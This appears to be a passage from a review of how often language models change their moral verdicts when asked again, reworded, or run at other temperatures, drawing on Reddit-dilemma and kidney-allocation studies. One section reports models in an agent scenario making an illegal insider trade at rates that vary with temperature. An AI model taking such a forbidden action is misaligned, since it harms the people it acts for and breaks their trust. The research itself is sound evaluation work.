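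With 10% dropout, the distance fell for 24 of the 32 models, rose for seven and stayed the same for one. The table includes two of the seven whose distance rose.

| Model | No dropout | 5% dropout | 10% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.703 | 0.673 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.808 | 1.663 | 1.300 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.958 | 0.964 | 1.066 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.170 | 1.262 | 1.291 |

The improvements mostly remained when the labels changed to "Option A" and "Option B", although the gain for Llama-3.2-3B shrank from 0.28 to 0.11. Models whose mutual information rose more also tended to move closer to people, but changes in conditional entropy were not significantly related to the distance.

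Kwon and colleagues see the results as a reason to make models less confident, but some of the improvement could come from choices becoming more random. A model that chose by coin toss would have nine effects of zero. Its distance from people would be about 1.1 to 1.2, based on the human effects reported by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. Before dropout, 18 of the 32 models had distances of 1.3 or more, so they matched people less well than coin tosses would. Adding randomness would tend to bring such models closer to people without improving their judgement.

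That cannot fully explain the result for Llama-3.1-70B, which started much closer to people's preferences than random choices would be. Dropout may have weakened preferences that were too strong. In tests of 52 models, bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that many had the same preferences as people, but stronger. For example, GPT-4's effect for saving people over pets was above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. A weaker bias towards one case number could also have changed the distances, because Kwon and colleagues followed Takemoto's 2024 setup, where Oh and Demberg found that the order of the options was unbalanced.

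Whatever the cause, a smaller distance is little evidence of how often a model flips, because an average effect, like a mean p, does not show how much p varies between scenarios. A model with an age effect of 0.5, about the same as people's, could have a pairwise flip rate anywhere from zero to 37.5% in the scenarios about age.

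## Repeated verdicts on everyday conflicts from Reddit

The dilemmas in the earlier studies are mostly short and invented. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva instead used 2,939 real conflicts posted between January and March 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. A model reads the whole post, picks one of five verdicts and explains its choice in a paragraph. The possible verdicts are that the narrator is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information.

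One narrator's girlfriend often suffers severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When she asks for a cup of Earl Grey tea, he asks if she is sure and tries to change her mind. She feels judged, and he wants to know if he was wrong to question her.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. They used a temperature of 0.4, which makes repeated answers more alike than they would be at the temperature of 1 used in the MoralChoice surveys. Each model judged every original post three times, and judged 200 of them 15 times. The models also judged 11 edited versions of each post, which added about 129,000 verdicts.

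### How often a second answer differed

Three runs of the same unedited post usually produced the same verdict. The table shows the share of posts whose verdicts were not unanimous and the implied pairwise flip rate, which is two-thirds of that share. The pairwise rate would be slightly higher if some posts received three different verdicts.

| Model | Not unanimous in 3 runs | Pairwise flip rate |
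|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.9% |
| Average | 8.3% | 5.5% |

On average, then, a model would change its verdict about once in every 18 repeats. Two models disagreed on 29% of posts, so switching to another model would change the verdict about five times as often as asking the same model again.

A flip matters more to the person asking if it changes whether the narrator is blamed. A change from "no one at fault" to "other person at fault" still clears the narrator, while a change to "everyone at fault" does not. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted 78 flips in the 15-run sample, of which 35 changed whether the narrator was blamed. If that proportion holds for all the posts, asking twice would produce this kind of flip about 2.5% of the time.

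The 15-run sample also gives each model's normalized entropy across the five verdicts. DeepSeek averaged 0.157 and Qwen an intermediate 0.093. DeepSeek's figure equals 0.36 bits, which implies a pairwise flip rate of at least about 13%. Its rate was only 9% when every post was run three times, so the 200 posts in the 15-run sample were probably harder than the rest.

### Seven older models

The same two researchers had run a similar test on an earlier generation of models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, collected three verdicts from each of seven models on 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023, except that GPT-4 judged each post only twice. They report consistency as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Because they also report how often each model used each verdict, one can convert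 alpha back:

pairwise flip rate ≈ (1 − α) × (1 − Σq²),

where the values of q are the shares of the five verdicts over all posts. The second factor is the disagreement one would expect between verdicts on two randomly chosen posts.

| Model | Krippendorff's alpha | Estimated pairwise flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.89 | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 20% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.65 | 8% |
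| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 23% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.41 | 32% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.37 | 22% |

Mistral has a higher alpha than PaLM 2, although it changed its verdict more than twice as often. PaLM 2 blamed the other person in 88% of posts, so a few changes lower its alpha sharply, while Mistral's verdicts were spread much more evenly across the categories.

The four newer models all changed their verdicts less than 10% of the time, while four of the seven older ones did so at least 20% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the posts differ and Sachdeva and van Nuenen used each model's default settings. Three of the four least consistent older models also had only about 7 billion parameters.

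### Posts that are unsteady before any edit

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva next asked whether the posts that received mixed verdicts on repetition were also those whose verdicts changed most after editing. They calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1, because using the same answers for both measurements would have created an artificial correlation. If a model's first verdict on a post happened to be unusual, it would raise the post's entropy and also make the verdicts on the edited versions look like flips.

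For all four models, verdicts flipped more often after an edit when the post had higher entropy, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. In a fitted curve, the flip rate was 15% to 25% at an entropy near 0.05 and 35% to 55% at an entropy of 0.4, depending on the model.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that edits push ambiguous cases toward one verdict or another. But splitting the sample does not remove chance from the flips, because each flip compares a single verdict on the original post, from run 1, with a single verdict on the edited post. With two possible verdicts, an entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 65% to 35%, so two answers to the unedited post would differ 45% of the time, which is in the middle of the range found after edits. At an entropy of 0.05, chance would produce flips only about 3% to 6% of the time, far less than the 15% to 25% observed.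 The effect of the edits is therefore easiest to see on posts where the model's verdict had seemed settled. These comparisons are approximate because fourteen runs give only a rough entropy for a single post.

Whether a model changes its verdict when asked again seems to depend partly on the post. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that when a model gave the same verdict in every run, a larger share of Reddit users had usually given that verdict too. Llama 2 and Gemma did not show this pattern.

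### Are small edits only noise?

Three of the 11 edits should not matter morally. They insert an irrelevant sentence, remove an inessential one, or change a trivial detail. One version adds that the weather was unusually warm, and another sets a conversation at breakfast. These edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute those changes largely to noise.

Their noise figure counts any disagreement among three runs, while the edit figure compares one new verdict with the majority of the three, so the first needs converting. Suppose a model gives one verdict with probability p and another with probability q = 1 − p. Then

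chance that three runs are not unanimous = 3pq,

chance that a fourth run differs from the majority of three = pq(1 + 4pq).

Suppose a model gives one verdict with probability p and the other with probability q. The chance that a fourth run differs from the majority of the first three, divided by the chance that those three disagree, is (1 + 4pq)/3. This ratio is close to one-third when the model nearly always gives the same verdict, and rises to two-thirds at an even split. At p = 0.9, three runs disagree 27% of the time, but a fourth differs from their majority only 12% of the time. The table multiplies each model's published noise by these two limits.

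| Model | Published noise | Comparable noise | Flips after surface edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% |
| Average | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 7.5% |

After surface edits, only DeepSeek's rate of verdict changes falls within the comparable range. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict about three to six times as often as chance would explain. The rates for GPT-4.1 and Claude exceed even their published noise, which isn't visible in the average over the four models. Surface edits thus seem to add about 2 to 5 percentage points to the rate of verdict changes.

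The ratio could exceed two-thirds if a model spread its answers over more than two verdicts, and it would reach 83% if the model spread them evenly over all five. Models that gave three identical verdicts on 87% to 96% of posts are far from an even spread.

If noise is measured as the share of items on which the runs were not unanimous, it also rises with the number of runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare pairs of texts ten times each at temperature zero. The verdict changed at least once on 20% of items, but two runs on the same item disagreed 6.4% of the time. If van Nuenen and Sachdeva had used ten runs instead of three, their noise figure would have been higher, and surface edits would have looked even more harmless by comparison.

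*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), a study of models that repeatedly process their own output, uses a fairer control. It runs the model twice without a change and once with one, then measures how often the second plain run and the altered run each differ from the first. Subtracting the plain run's rate from the altered run's gives the rate of extra flips. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's three baseline runs would allow the same calculation.

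Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also point out that surface edits moved verdicts about equally in all directions. The edits therefore did not favour one party, but the changes were not necessarily random, since an edit could reliably turn some posts against the narrator and as many others in the narrator's favour. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) similarly found that, for models that use software tools, rewording the prompts changed which tasks the models passed more than it changed their average score. Rewording also had a larger effect than rerunning the same prompts.

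Some surface edits may have changed more than surface details. Two people checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8. In a post about body image, the edit removed the narrator's age, sex, height and weight. At least three of the four models then changed their verdict, as a human reader might reasonably have done.

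Longer irrelevant passages can have larger effects. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* placed short stories before the instructions for judging 250 posts from the same forum. The average change in a verdict's probability was as large as 28 percentage points, depending on the model, the verdict and the story's tone. The direction of the change varied between models.

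### Retelling the post

Two other edits retell the post in neutral language without references to Reddit, one in the first person and the other in the third. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call these edits changes of point of view. The edits changed far more verdicts than chance can explain: 24.3% overall, ranging from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the point of view. The posts were already in the first person, so the first-person version mostly changes the vocabulary. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" becomes "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" ("AITA" abbreviates the forum's name.) This version changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. The prompts printed in the paper also give the retold posts new verdict labels, such as "At_Fault" in place of "You're the Asshole".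 A model may be less likely to call someone an asshole than to find the same person at fault. Much of the 24.3% could therefore come from replacing the forum's slang and labels, and only the 6-point difference between the two versions is evidence that the point of view matters.

The remaining six edits add a persuasive cue, such as the narrator's friends taking a side or the narrator admitting to a pattern of bad behaviour. These edits changed 10.8% of verdicts. Some of the cues are evidence, so changing the verdict may be reasonable.

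In the tea post, three of the four models first found no one at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced the narrator's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three models blamed him, and Claude described him as "paternalistic". Three models are unlikely to have moved to the same new verdict by chance, but measuring the effect in each model would require repeating both versions. Across all the posts, such statements raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by only 1.9 percentage points.

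### Which verdicts change most

Verdicts that blame one side were steadier after edits than verdicts that blame both sides or neither.

| Original verdict | Changed after an edit |
|---|---|
| No one at fault | 54.0% |
| Everyone at fault | 50.6% |
| Narrator at fault | 29.8% |
| Other person at fault | 8.9% |

The order of these rates is more trustworthy than their exact values, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. "Other person at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, so the rates should average at least 18%, but the paper reports an overall rate of 12.4%. Its discussion of the tea post also gives 30.2% as the overall rate for "no one at fault".

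Van Nuenen and Sachdeva see the pattern as a sign of real moral ambiguity, which is plausible, but chance would produce some of it. Suppose that on some post a model blames the other person 70% of the time and no one 30% of the time. The majority of three runs will be "no one at fault" in about 22% of cases, and the next answer will then differ 70% of the time, compared with 30% when the majority blames the other person. The rarer verdict therefore looks more fragile even though the post and the model are the same. Comparing the flip rate after edits with the flip rate on simple repeats, separately for each original verdict, would show how much fragility the edits add.

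Models with similar flip rates can also differ in how often a flip changes whether they blame the narrator. Averaged over all 11 edits, GPT-4.1 changed about 12% of its verdicts and Qwen about 13%. But only 28% of GPT-4.1's flips changed whether it blamed the narrator, compared with 78% of Qwen's. An edit therefore changed whether the model blamed the narrator about 3% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 10% of the time with Qwen.

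### Changing the layout of the prompt

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for a verdict, without editing the posts. The standard prompt asks for the verdict first and the explanation second. One alternative reverses that order. Another moves the instructions to the system prompt, a separate block of text that sets a chatbot's general behaviour. A third gives the model only the post, and a language model then classifies the free-form reply. The table shows how often the verdict differed from the standard one on 100 posts.

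| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | Free-form reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 30% | 21% | 69% |

With 100 posts, each figure has a standard error of about 3 to 5 points, so chance accounts for only a small part of most of them. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict least often of the four models when asked again, but moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts. A low flip rate on repeats is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to a different layout. The printed prompts also differ slightly in wording, so the position of the instructions may not be the only cause.

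The figures for free-form replies probably overstate the change. Two people who sorted 59 replies into the five categories agreed on 68% of them, and the classifier agreed with one person on only 48% and with the other on 56%. In addition, 21% of free-form replies to the unedited posts contained no verdict. Agreement was much higher on the simpler question of whether the narrator was to blame, and the layout clearly affected the answer. The share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% with the standard prompt to 9.2% in free-form advice. A person who just tells a chatbot about a quarrel is therefore much less likely to be told they were wrong than one who asks for a ruling.

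### Four reasoning models

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated the layout test with four models that reason at length before answering. They used 1,200 texts (100 originals and 100 examples of each of the 11 edits) and left out the free-form layout. The table compares each reasoning model with a standard model from the same developer.

| Reasoning model | Same verdict in all three layouts | Standard model | Same verdict in all three layouts |
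|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78.4% | GPT-4.1 | 58.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 69.2% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61.3% | DeepSeek V3 | 58.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 64.0% | Qwen 2.5 | 59.6% |

The Claude and DeepSeek pairs are the only ones in which both members share an underlying model. Their gains of 1.4 and 2.7 points are small next to a standard error of about 2 points. OpenAI's o3-mini did much better than GPT-4.1, but the two differ in more than reasoning.

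Surface edits changed 12.9% to 26.9% of the reasoning models' verdicts, compared with 7% to 8% for the standard models. The smaller sample makes this comparison uncertain, but the results don't suggest that reasoning makes models less sensitive to irrelevant details.

The reasoning of three of the four models is visible, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva could look for places where a model reconsidered its view or tested the opposite case. Posts where this happened under all three layouts received the same verdict under all three only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% for posts where it never happened. When one model reconsidered a post, the others usually did too, which suggests that difficult posts cause both the reconsidering and the changes of verdict.

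All these figures for reasoning models measure how often verdicts change when the wording changes. The nearest evidence on repeating the same question comes from a small pilot in which o3-mini judged 20 posts at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Its verdict changed between settings on three posts, which may be due to either chance or the change in effort. With so few posts, the true share of verdicts that change could be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

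## What temperature does to the flip rate

The studies so far used temperatures from 0 to 1, and this difference alone can change a model's flip rate severalfold. One can calculate the effect exactly when the model makes its choice in a single token, but it is much harder to predict when the model writes several sentences first. In that case, a higher temperature can also change which answer the model usually gives.

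### The formula for a one-token choice

Before drawing a token, the software divides every token's score by the temperature T and then turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores of the two options differ by g, the probability of the favoured one is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

The odds at temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. Suppose a model refuses to help the dying mother 80% of the time at temperature 1, so the odds of refusal are 4 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 4², or 16 to 1. The model then refuses 94% of the time, and two of its answers differ 11% of the time instead of 32%. At a temperature of 2, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and two answers differ 44% of the time.

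The table gives the pairwise flip rate for three strengths of preference.

| p at T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 49% | 48% | 46% | 43% | 39% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 44% | 32% | 21% | 11% | 6% | almost 0 |
| 0.95 | 30% | 9.5% | 3% | 0.6% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

A moderate cut in temperature nearly eliminates flips on dilemmas where the model has a clear preference, but has little effect where the model is almost evenly split. Low temperatures also widen the relative difference in flip rates between models. At temperature 1, a model that gives its preferred answer 80% of the time flips about 3 times as often as one that gives it 95% of the time. At temperature 0.4, the first model flips about 46 times as often as the second.

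Flip rates from studies run at different temperatures therefore cannot be compared directly, and converting exactly between them requires p for each dilemma rather than just the average flip rate. For example, the Reddit verdicts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected at a temperature of 0.4 imply an average flip rate of 5.5%. With two possible verdicts, the average at temperature 1 could be anywhere from 5.5% to about 31%. It would stay at 5.5% if the model were exactly even on 11% of posts and completely settled on the rest, because temperature changes neither. It would rise to about 31% if every post had the same flip rate.

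### Testing the formula

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* compared the token probabilities of two open models with the moral verdicts they gave when sampled at temperature 1. Nemotron's verdicts matched its token probabilities at a temperature of 1.00, while Qwen's matched at 0.90, so Qwen was slightly steadier than its token probabilities implied. For a dilemma with p = 0.8, the lower temperature would reduce the pairwise flip rate from 32% to 29%.

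Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) tested several temperatures in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. They had models play 100 characters and rate 30 items from a moral psychology questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. The models gave each rating before their reasoning, so the choice was a single token. For five OpenAI models, the researchers used the same formula, extended to six options, to calculate how much the ratings would vary at each temperature. They then collected 50 real answers per question from the smallest models at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and the results agreed well with the calculation.

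The five models ranked in the same order at every temperature tested, but the gaps between them grew as the temperature fell, as the table above suggests. The study's main comparison of 15 models used a temperature of 0.1, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings varied about 33 times less than those of DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4. At temperature 1, the ratio would probably be much smaller.

A model's flip rate can change greatly with temperature while its order of preferences stays the same, because changing the temperature multiplies every gap between two options by the same factor. Two studies that found little effect from temperature measured something other than flips. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted preference scores to the choices of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and found correlations above 0.99 between the scores at different temperatures. *EMNLP* (2025) tested models in the role of teachers,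 and found that temperature had only a minor effect on their moral development scores.

### Temperature sweeps on moral dilemmas

*Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) varied the temperature for four chatbots on 472 moral scenarios. In one, a divorced mother can enter a sham marriage to get free medical care for her sick child. The chatbots stated their choice before their reason. The table shows how often the choice differed from the one made at temperature zero.

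| Model | T = 0.25 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.75 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| Gemini | 0% | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Ernie | 3% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| ChatGLM | 19% | 20% | 20% | 21% |

As the formula predicts, ChatGPT and Gemini almost never change their answers at low temperatures and do so more often at high ones. If the answer at temperature zero is always the favoured one, ChatGPT's 6% is its minority share at temperature 1, which implies a pairwise flip rate of 6% to 11%. In a separate test that supports this estimate, ChatGPT gave differing answers in 11% of cases when asked the same question three times, which corresponds to a pairwise rate of about 7%.

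ChatGLM changed its answers more often than expected at a temperature of 0.25. Its choices were not unanimous in 44% of cases over three rounds, so any two rounds differed about 29% of the time. To change its answers that often at 0.25, it would need to be almost exactly evenly split between the options on about two-fifths of the scenarios. Alternatively, the service may not have applied the requested temperature. Temperature may have had little to do with these changes.

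In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of temperatures by asking nine models which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients in the 14 cases differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. The researchers ran each model through the cases 10 times at temperature 0, 60 times at 1 and 10 times at 2. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced gibberish at 2. For the other eight models, the published shares imply an average pairwise flip rate of 1.5% at temperature 0, 3.4% at 1 and 3.1% at 2. Even at temperature 2, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 10 times in 12 of the 14 cases.

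The results at temperature 1 may not be comparable with the others. In the same two cases, six models preferred one patient at temperatures 0 and 2 and the other at 1. Under the formula, temperature never changes which option is favoured. In one of these cases, the models chose the heavier drinker at 0 and 2, although they preferred lighter drinkers elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that the two patients' descriptions were in a different order in some of the runs. Comparing only temperatures 0 and 2 avoids this problem, and the average flip rate still roughly doubles.

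Claude 3.5 Haiku gave mixed answers in six of the 14 cases at temperature zero, with an average pairwise flip rate of 19%, compared with 10% at temperature 1. Its earlier answers stayed in the conversation, so a single early change would alter every later prompt. Four of the six cases had the same 3–7 split, as expected if the same three conversations had diverged from the other seven. When Dickerson and colleagues asked each question without the earlier ones, Claude's preferred patient changed in five of the 14 cases. Much of the 19% may therefore reflect different prompts rather than different answers to the same prompt.

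In a version of the test that also allowed a coin toss, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin at a temperature of 2. They also often wrote gibberish, so the researchers asked again until they got a clear decision. A flip rate based on such answers describes only the readable replies.

### When the model writes before it chooses

The formula assumes that temperature acts on the choice alone. If the model first writes an argument, temperature also affects which argument it writes.

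Suppose a model can begin its reply about the dying mother in eight ways. One opening, about the duty not to kill, has a probability of 30% and always leads to refusal. The other seven, all about her suffering, have a probability of 10% each and always lead to assisting. At temperature zero the model always writes the most likely opening, so it always refuses. At temperature 1 it assists 70% of the time. The next table applies the temperature formula to the choice of opening.

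| Temperature | Chance of assisting | Pairwise flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 49% |
| 1 | 70% | 42% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |

The favoured answer reverses between temperatures of 0.5 and 1, and the flip rate rises and then falls. Neither can happen when the model chooses between two options with a single token. So the answer a model gives at temperature zero may not be the one it gives most often at its normal setting.

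*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports large temperature effects in a dilemma where the model acts as an agent that can make an illegal trade using inside information. The researchers tested seven models at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 samples at each. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the model made the trade, and the pairwise flip rate can be calculated from it.

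| Model | Violation rate | Pairwise flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at T = 0, 53.3% at T = 0.6 | 10%, then 50% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at T = 0, about 30% from T = 0.7 | 3%, then 42% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 59% to 76% at all temperatures | 36% to 48% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B | 0% at all temperatures | 0% |

DeepSeek's violation rate fell again above a temperature of 0.6. In a one-token choice, raising the temperature only moves the split closer to even, so this fall suggests that temperature changed the course of the reply. Some of the fall may be chance, because repeated runs at the same temperature differed by 3 to 10 percentage points. Mistral's rate fell slightly as the temperature rose.

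The three models that never made the trade may have firm preferences, or they may have learned to recognise the scenario, which was already published. Libert and colleagues could not tell which. When they varied the scenario's names and phrasing at a fixed temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.3's violation rate ranged from 0% to 88.7%. Changing the temperature moved no model's rate by more than 48 points, so wording can matter more than temperature.

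Models also differ in how steady they are at the same temperature. In another scenario, also run at 0.7, an agent for a financial service could tell a customer about its data policy or just send a link. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the policy, but six of the nine models had decisiveness scores that imply pairwise flip rates above 40%. These figures pool answers to five paraphrases of the scenario, so they include flips caused by wording.

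### Refusals and grading tasks

Two studies that did not use moral dilemmas repeated the same questions at different temperatures. Larsen sent four small models 876 harmful requests, five times at each temperature, and had another model label each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. The table shows the share of requests whose five labels were not all the same.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
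|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |

These figures are higher than pairwise flip rates would be. If Llama's replies moved between only two labels, its 23.6% corresponds to a pairwise rate of about 9% to 13%, and its 5.1% to a rate between 2% and 3%. Qwen 3's figure hardly changed above a temperature of 0.3, so the effect of raising the temperature also depends on the model.

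In Yagubyan's comparisons of paired texts, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the average minority share from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the reduction comes from the smaller sample at temperature 0, which was 10 trials instead of 50. The remaining disagreement may partly reflect the shuffled order of the texts, because temperature 0 does not remove position bias. That could explain why GPT-4.1-mini still split evenly on one question.

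### Why answers still change at temperature zero

Replies can vary at temperature zero because the token scores can differ slightly between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

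The order of the additions changes because servers process requests from several users together, in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software splits up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. A person who sends the same prompt twice may share the server with a different number of users each time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that a prompt can produce different tokens in a batch than it does alone.

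In September 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab concluded that nearly all services give varying results because the load on the server, and with it the batch size, varies (quoted in Willison, 2025). They argued that an older explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, is not the main cause. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also notes that the same batch can give exactly the same result every time, but a request may land in a different batch.

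These differences are tiny, and they usually change a token only when two tokens have almost the same score, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes. A one-token moral choice should therefore flip at temperature zero only if the two answers have almost the same score. A long reply is more likely to change because it has more tokens, and one changed token can alter the text that follows. If each of 500 tokens had a 1-in-1,000 chance of changing, 39% of replies would change somewhere.

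Measurements on other tasks confirm that long replies diverge easily. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models at temperature zero in 12 setups that varied the type and number of graphics processors and the batch size. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%. Models that reason before answering began to write different text within about 100 tokens on nearly every problem. A person using a single service would probably see less variation, since the setups differed in hardware as well as batch size.

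A model can reword its reply without changing its decision. In Larsen's tests at temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 wrote five identical replies to only 17.6% of the requests, but the labels for its replies differed on 9.2%. For 9 of the 81 requests with mixed labels, all five replies were identical, so the labelling model caused those differences. Llama wrote five identical replies to 73.4% of the requests.

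The insider-trading results are more extreme. Mistral's violation rate was between 59% and 76% even at temperature zero, so two of its answers would have differed at least 36% of the time. Libert and colleagues also found that the variation between repeated sets of 300 runs did not shrink at low temperatures. If their figure of 3 to 10 points is the difference between the highest and lowest of the six sets, ordinary sampling error would explain most of it. The mixed answers at temperature zero are more surprising, and the study does not establish whether rounding or some other feature of the service caused them.

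Rounding also affects the probabilities at higher temperatures, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out, but its effect on flips is usually negligible for a one-token choice. If rounding moved p back and forth between 0.79 and 0.81, it would add only 0.02 percentage points to a pairwise flip rate of 32%.

Software can prevent these changes by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab released such a method, which reportedly slows the main calculations by about 20%, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a program for running models. Storing numbers with more digits also helps. With either method, a flip rate of zero would still be weak evidence of a firm preference, because a model with p = 0.51 at temperature 1 would repeat its answer every time at temperature zero,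 and so would one with p = 0.99.

### Models that do not accept every temperature

Researchers cannot always set the temperature they want. In May 2026, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* reported that Anthropic's interface did not allow temperature zero when Claude used extended thinking, and that the OpenAI interface it used had a default above zero. The study therefore ran Claude and the OpenAI models at their default settings, and ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 at zero. Differences in flip rate between the two groups could come from the settings as well as the models. A fairer comparison would run every model at a temperature that all of them support, and report that temperature alongside the flip rate.

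## Repeated answers when the model reasons or writes at length first

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the evidence is mixed on whether this makes their repeated answers more consistent. Reasoning made most of the tested models more consistent on choices that people find easy. But on a well-known dilemma about pushing someone off a bridge, OpenAI's reasoning models changed their answers far more often than its ordinary models did.

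### How reasoning can raise or lower the flip rate

A model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer, is randomly sampled like the rest of its output. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that one trace is too little evidence of how a model decides, because the model could have written many others.

Suppose that 80% of a model's traces about the dying mother end in refusal. As the model writes, a sentence about the duty not to kill may raise the chance of refusal to 95%, and one about her pain may lower it to 40%. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks these changes by stopping a trace at several points and sampling many continuations from each. By the end of a trace, the chance may be close to 0% or 100%, so the model looks certain. But the average over all traces stays at 80% throughout, because the starting figure already counts every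 way the trace could go. Two fresh traces still lead to different answers 32% of the time.

Reasoning therefore lowers the flip rate only if it makes the overall split more lopsided than it is for instant answers. This could happen if the model draws several considerations as it reasons and follows the majority. Suppose each consideration has an 80% chance of favouring refusal. A model that answers at once follows the first one that comes up, so its flip rate is 32%. If it instead draws five independently and follows the majority, it refuses 94% of the time and its flip rate drops to 11%. Reasoning of this kind would help less in harder cases, where the considerations are more evenly balanced. If each has only a 60% chance of favouring refusal, the flip rate drops from 48% to just 43%, and at an even split it stays at 50%.

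Training may also make the reasoning traces more alike. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a model before and after training that rewarded correct answers. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the trained model's output had less than half the entropy of the original model's output at the same temperature. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the effect on them may be weaker.

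Reasoning can also make a model's answers more evenly split. A model that refuses in 95% of its instant answers, perhaps by default, has a flip rate of 9.5%. If reasoning brings up arguments for assisting and only 60% of traces end in refusal, the rate rises to 48%. Weighing several considerations against each other may also fail to make the answer more consistent, because each sentence builds on the ones before it, and the later considerations may only repeat the first.

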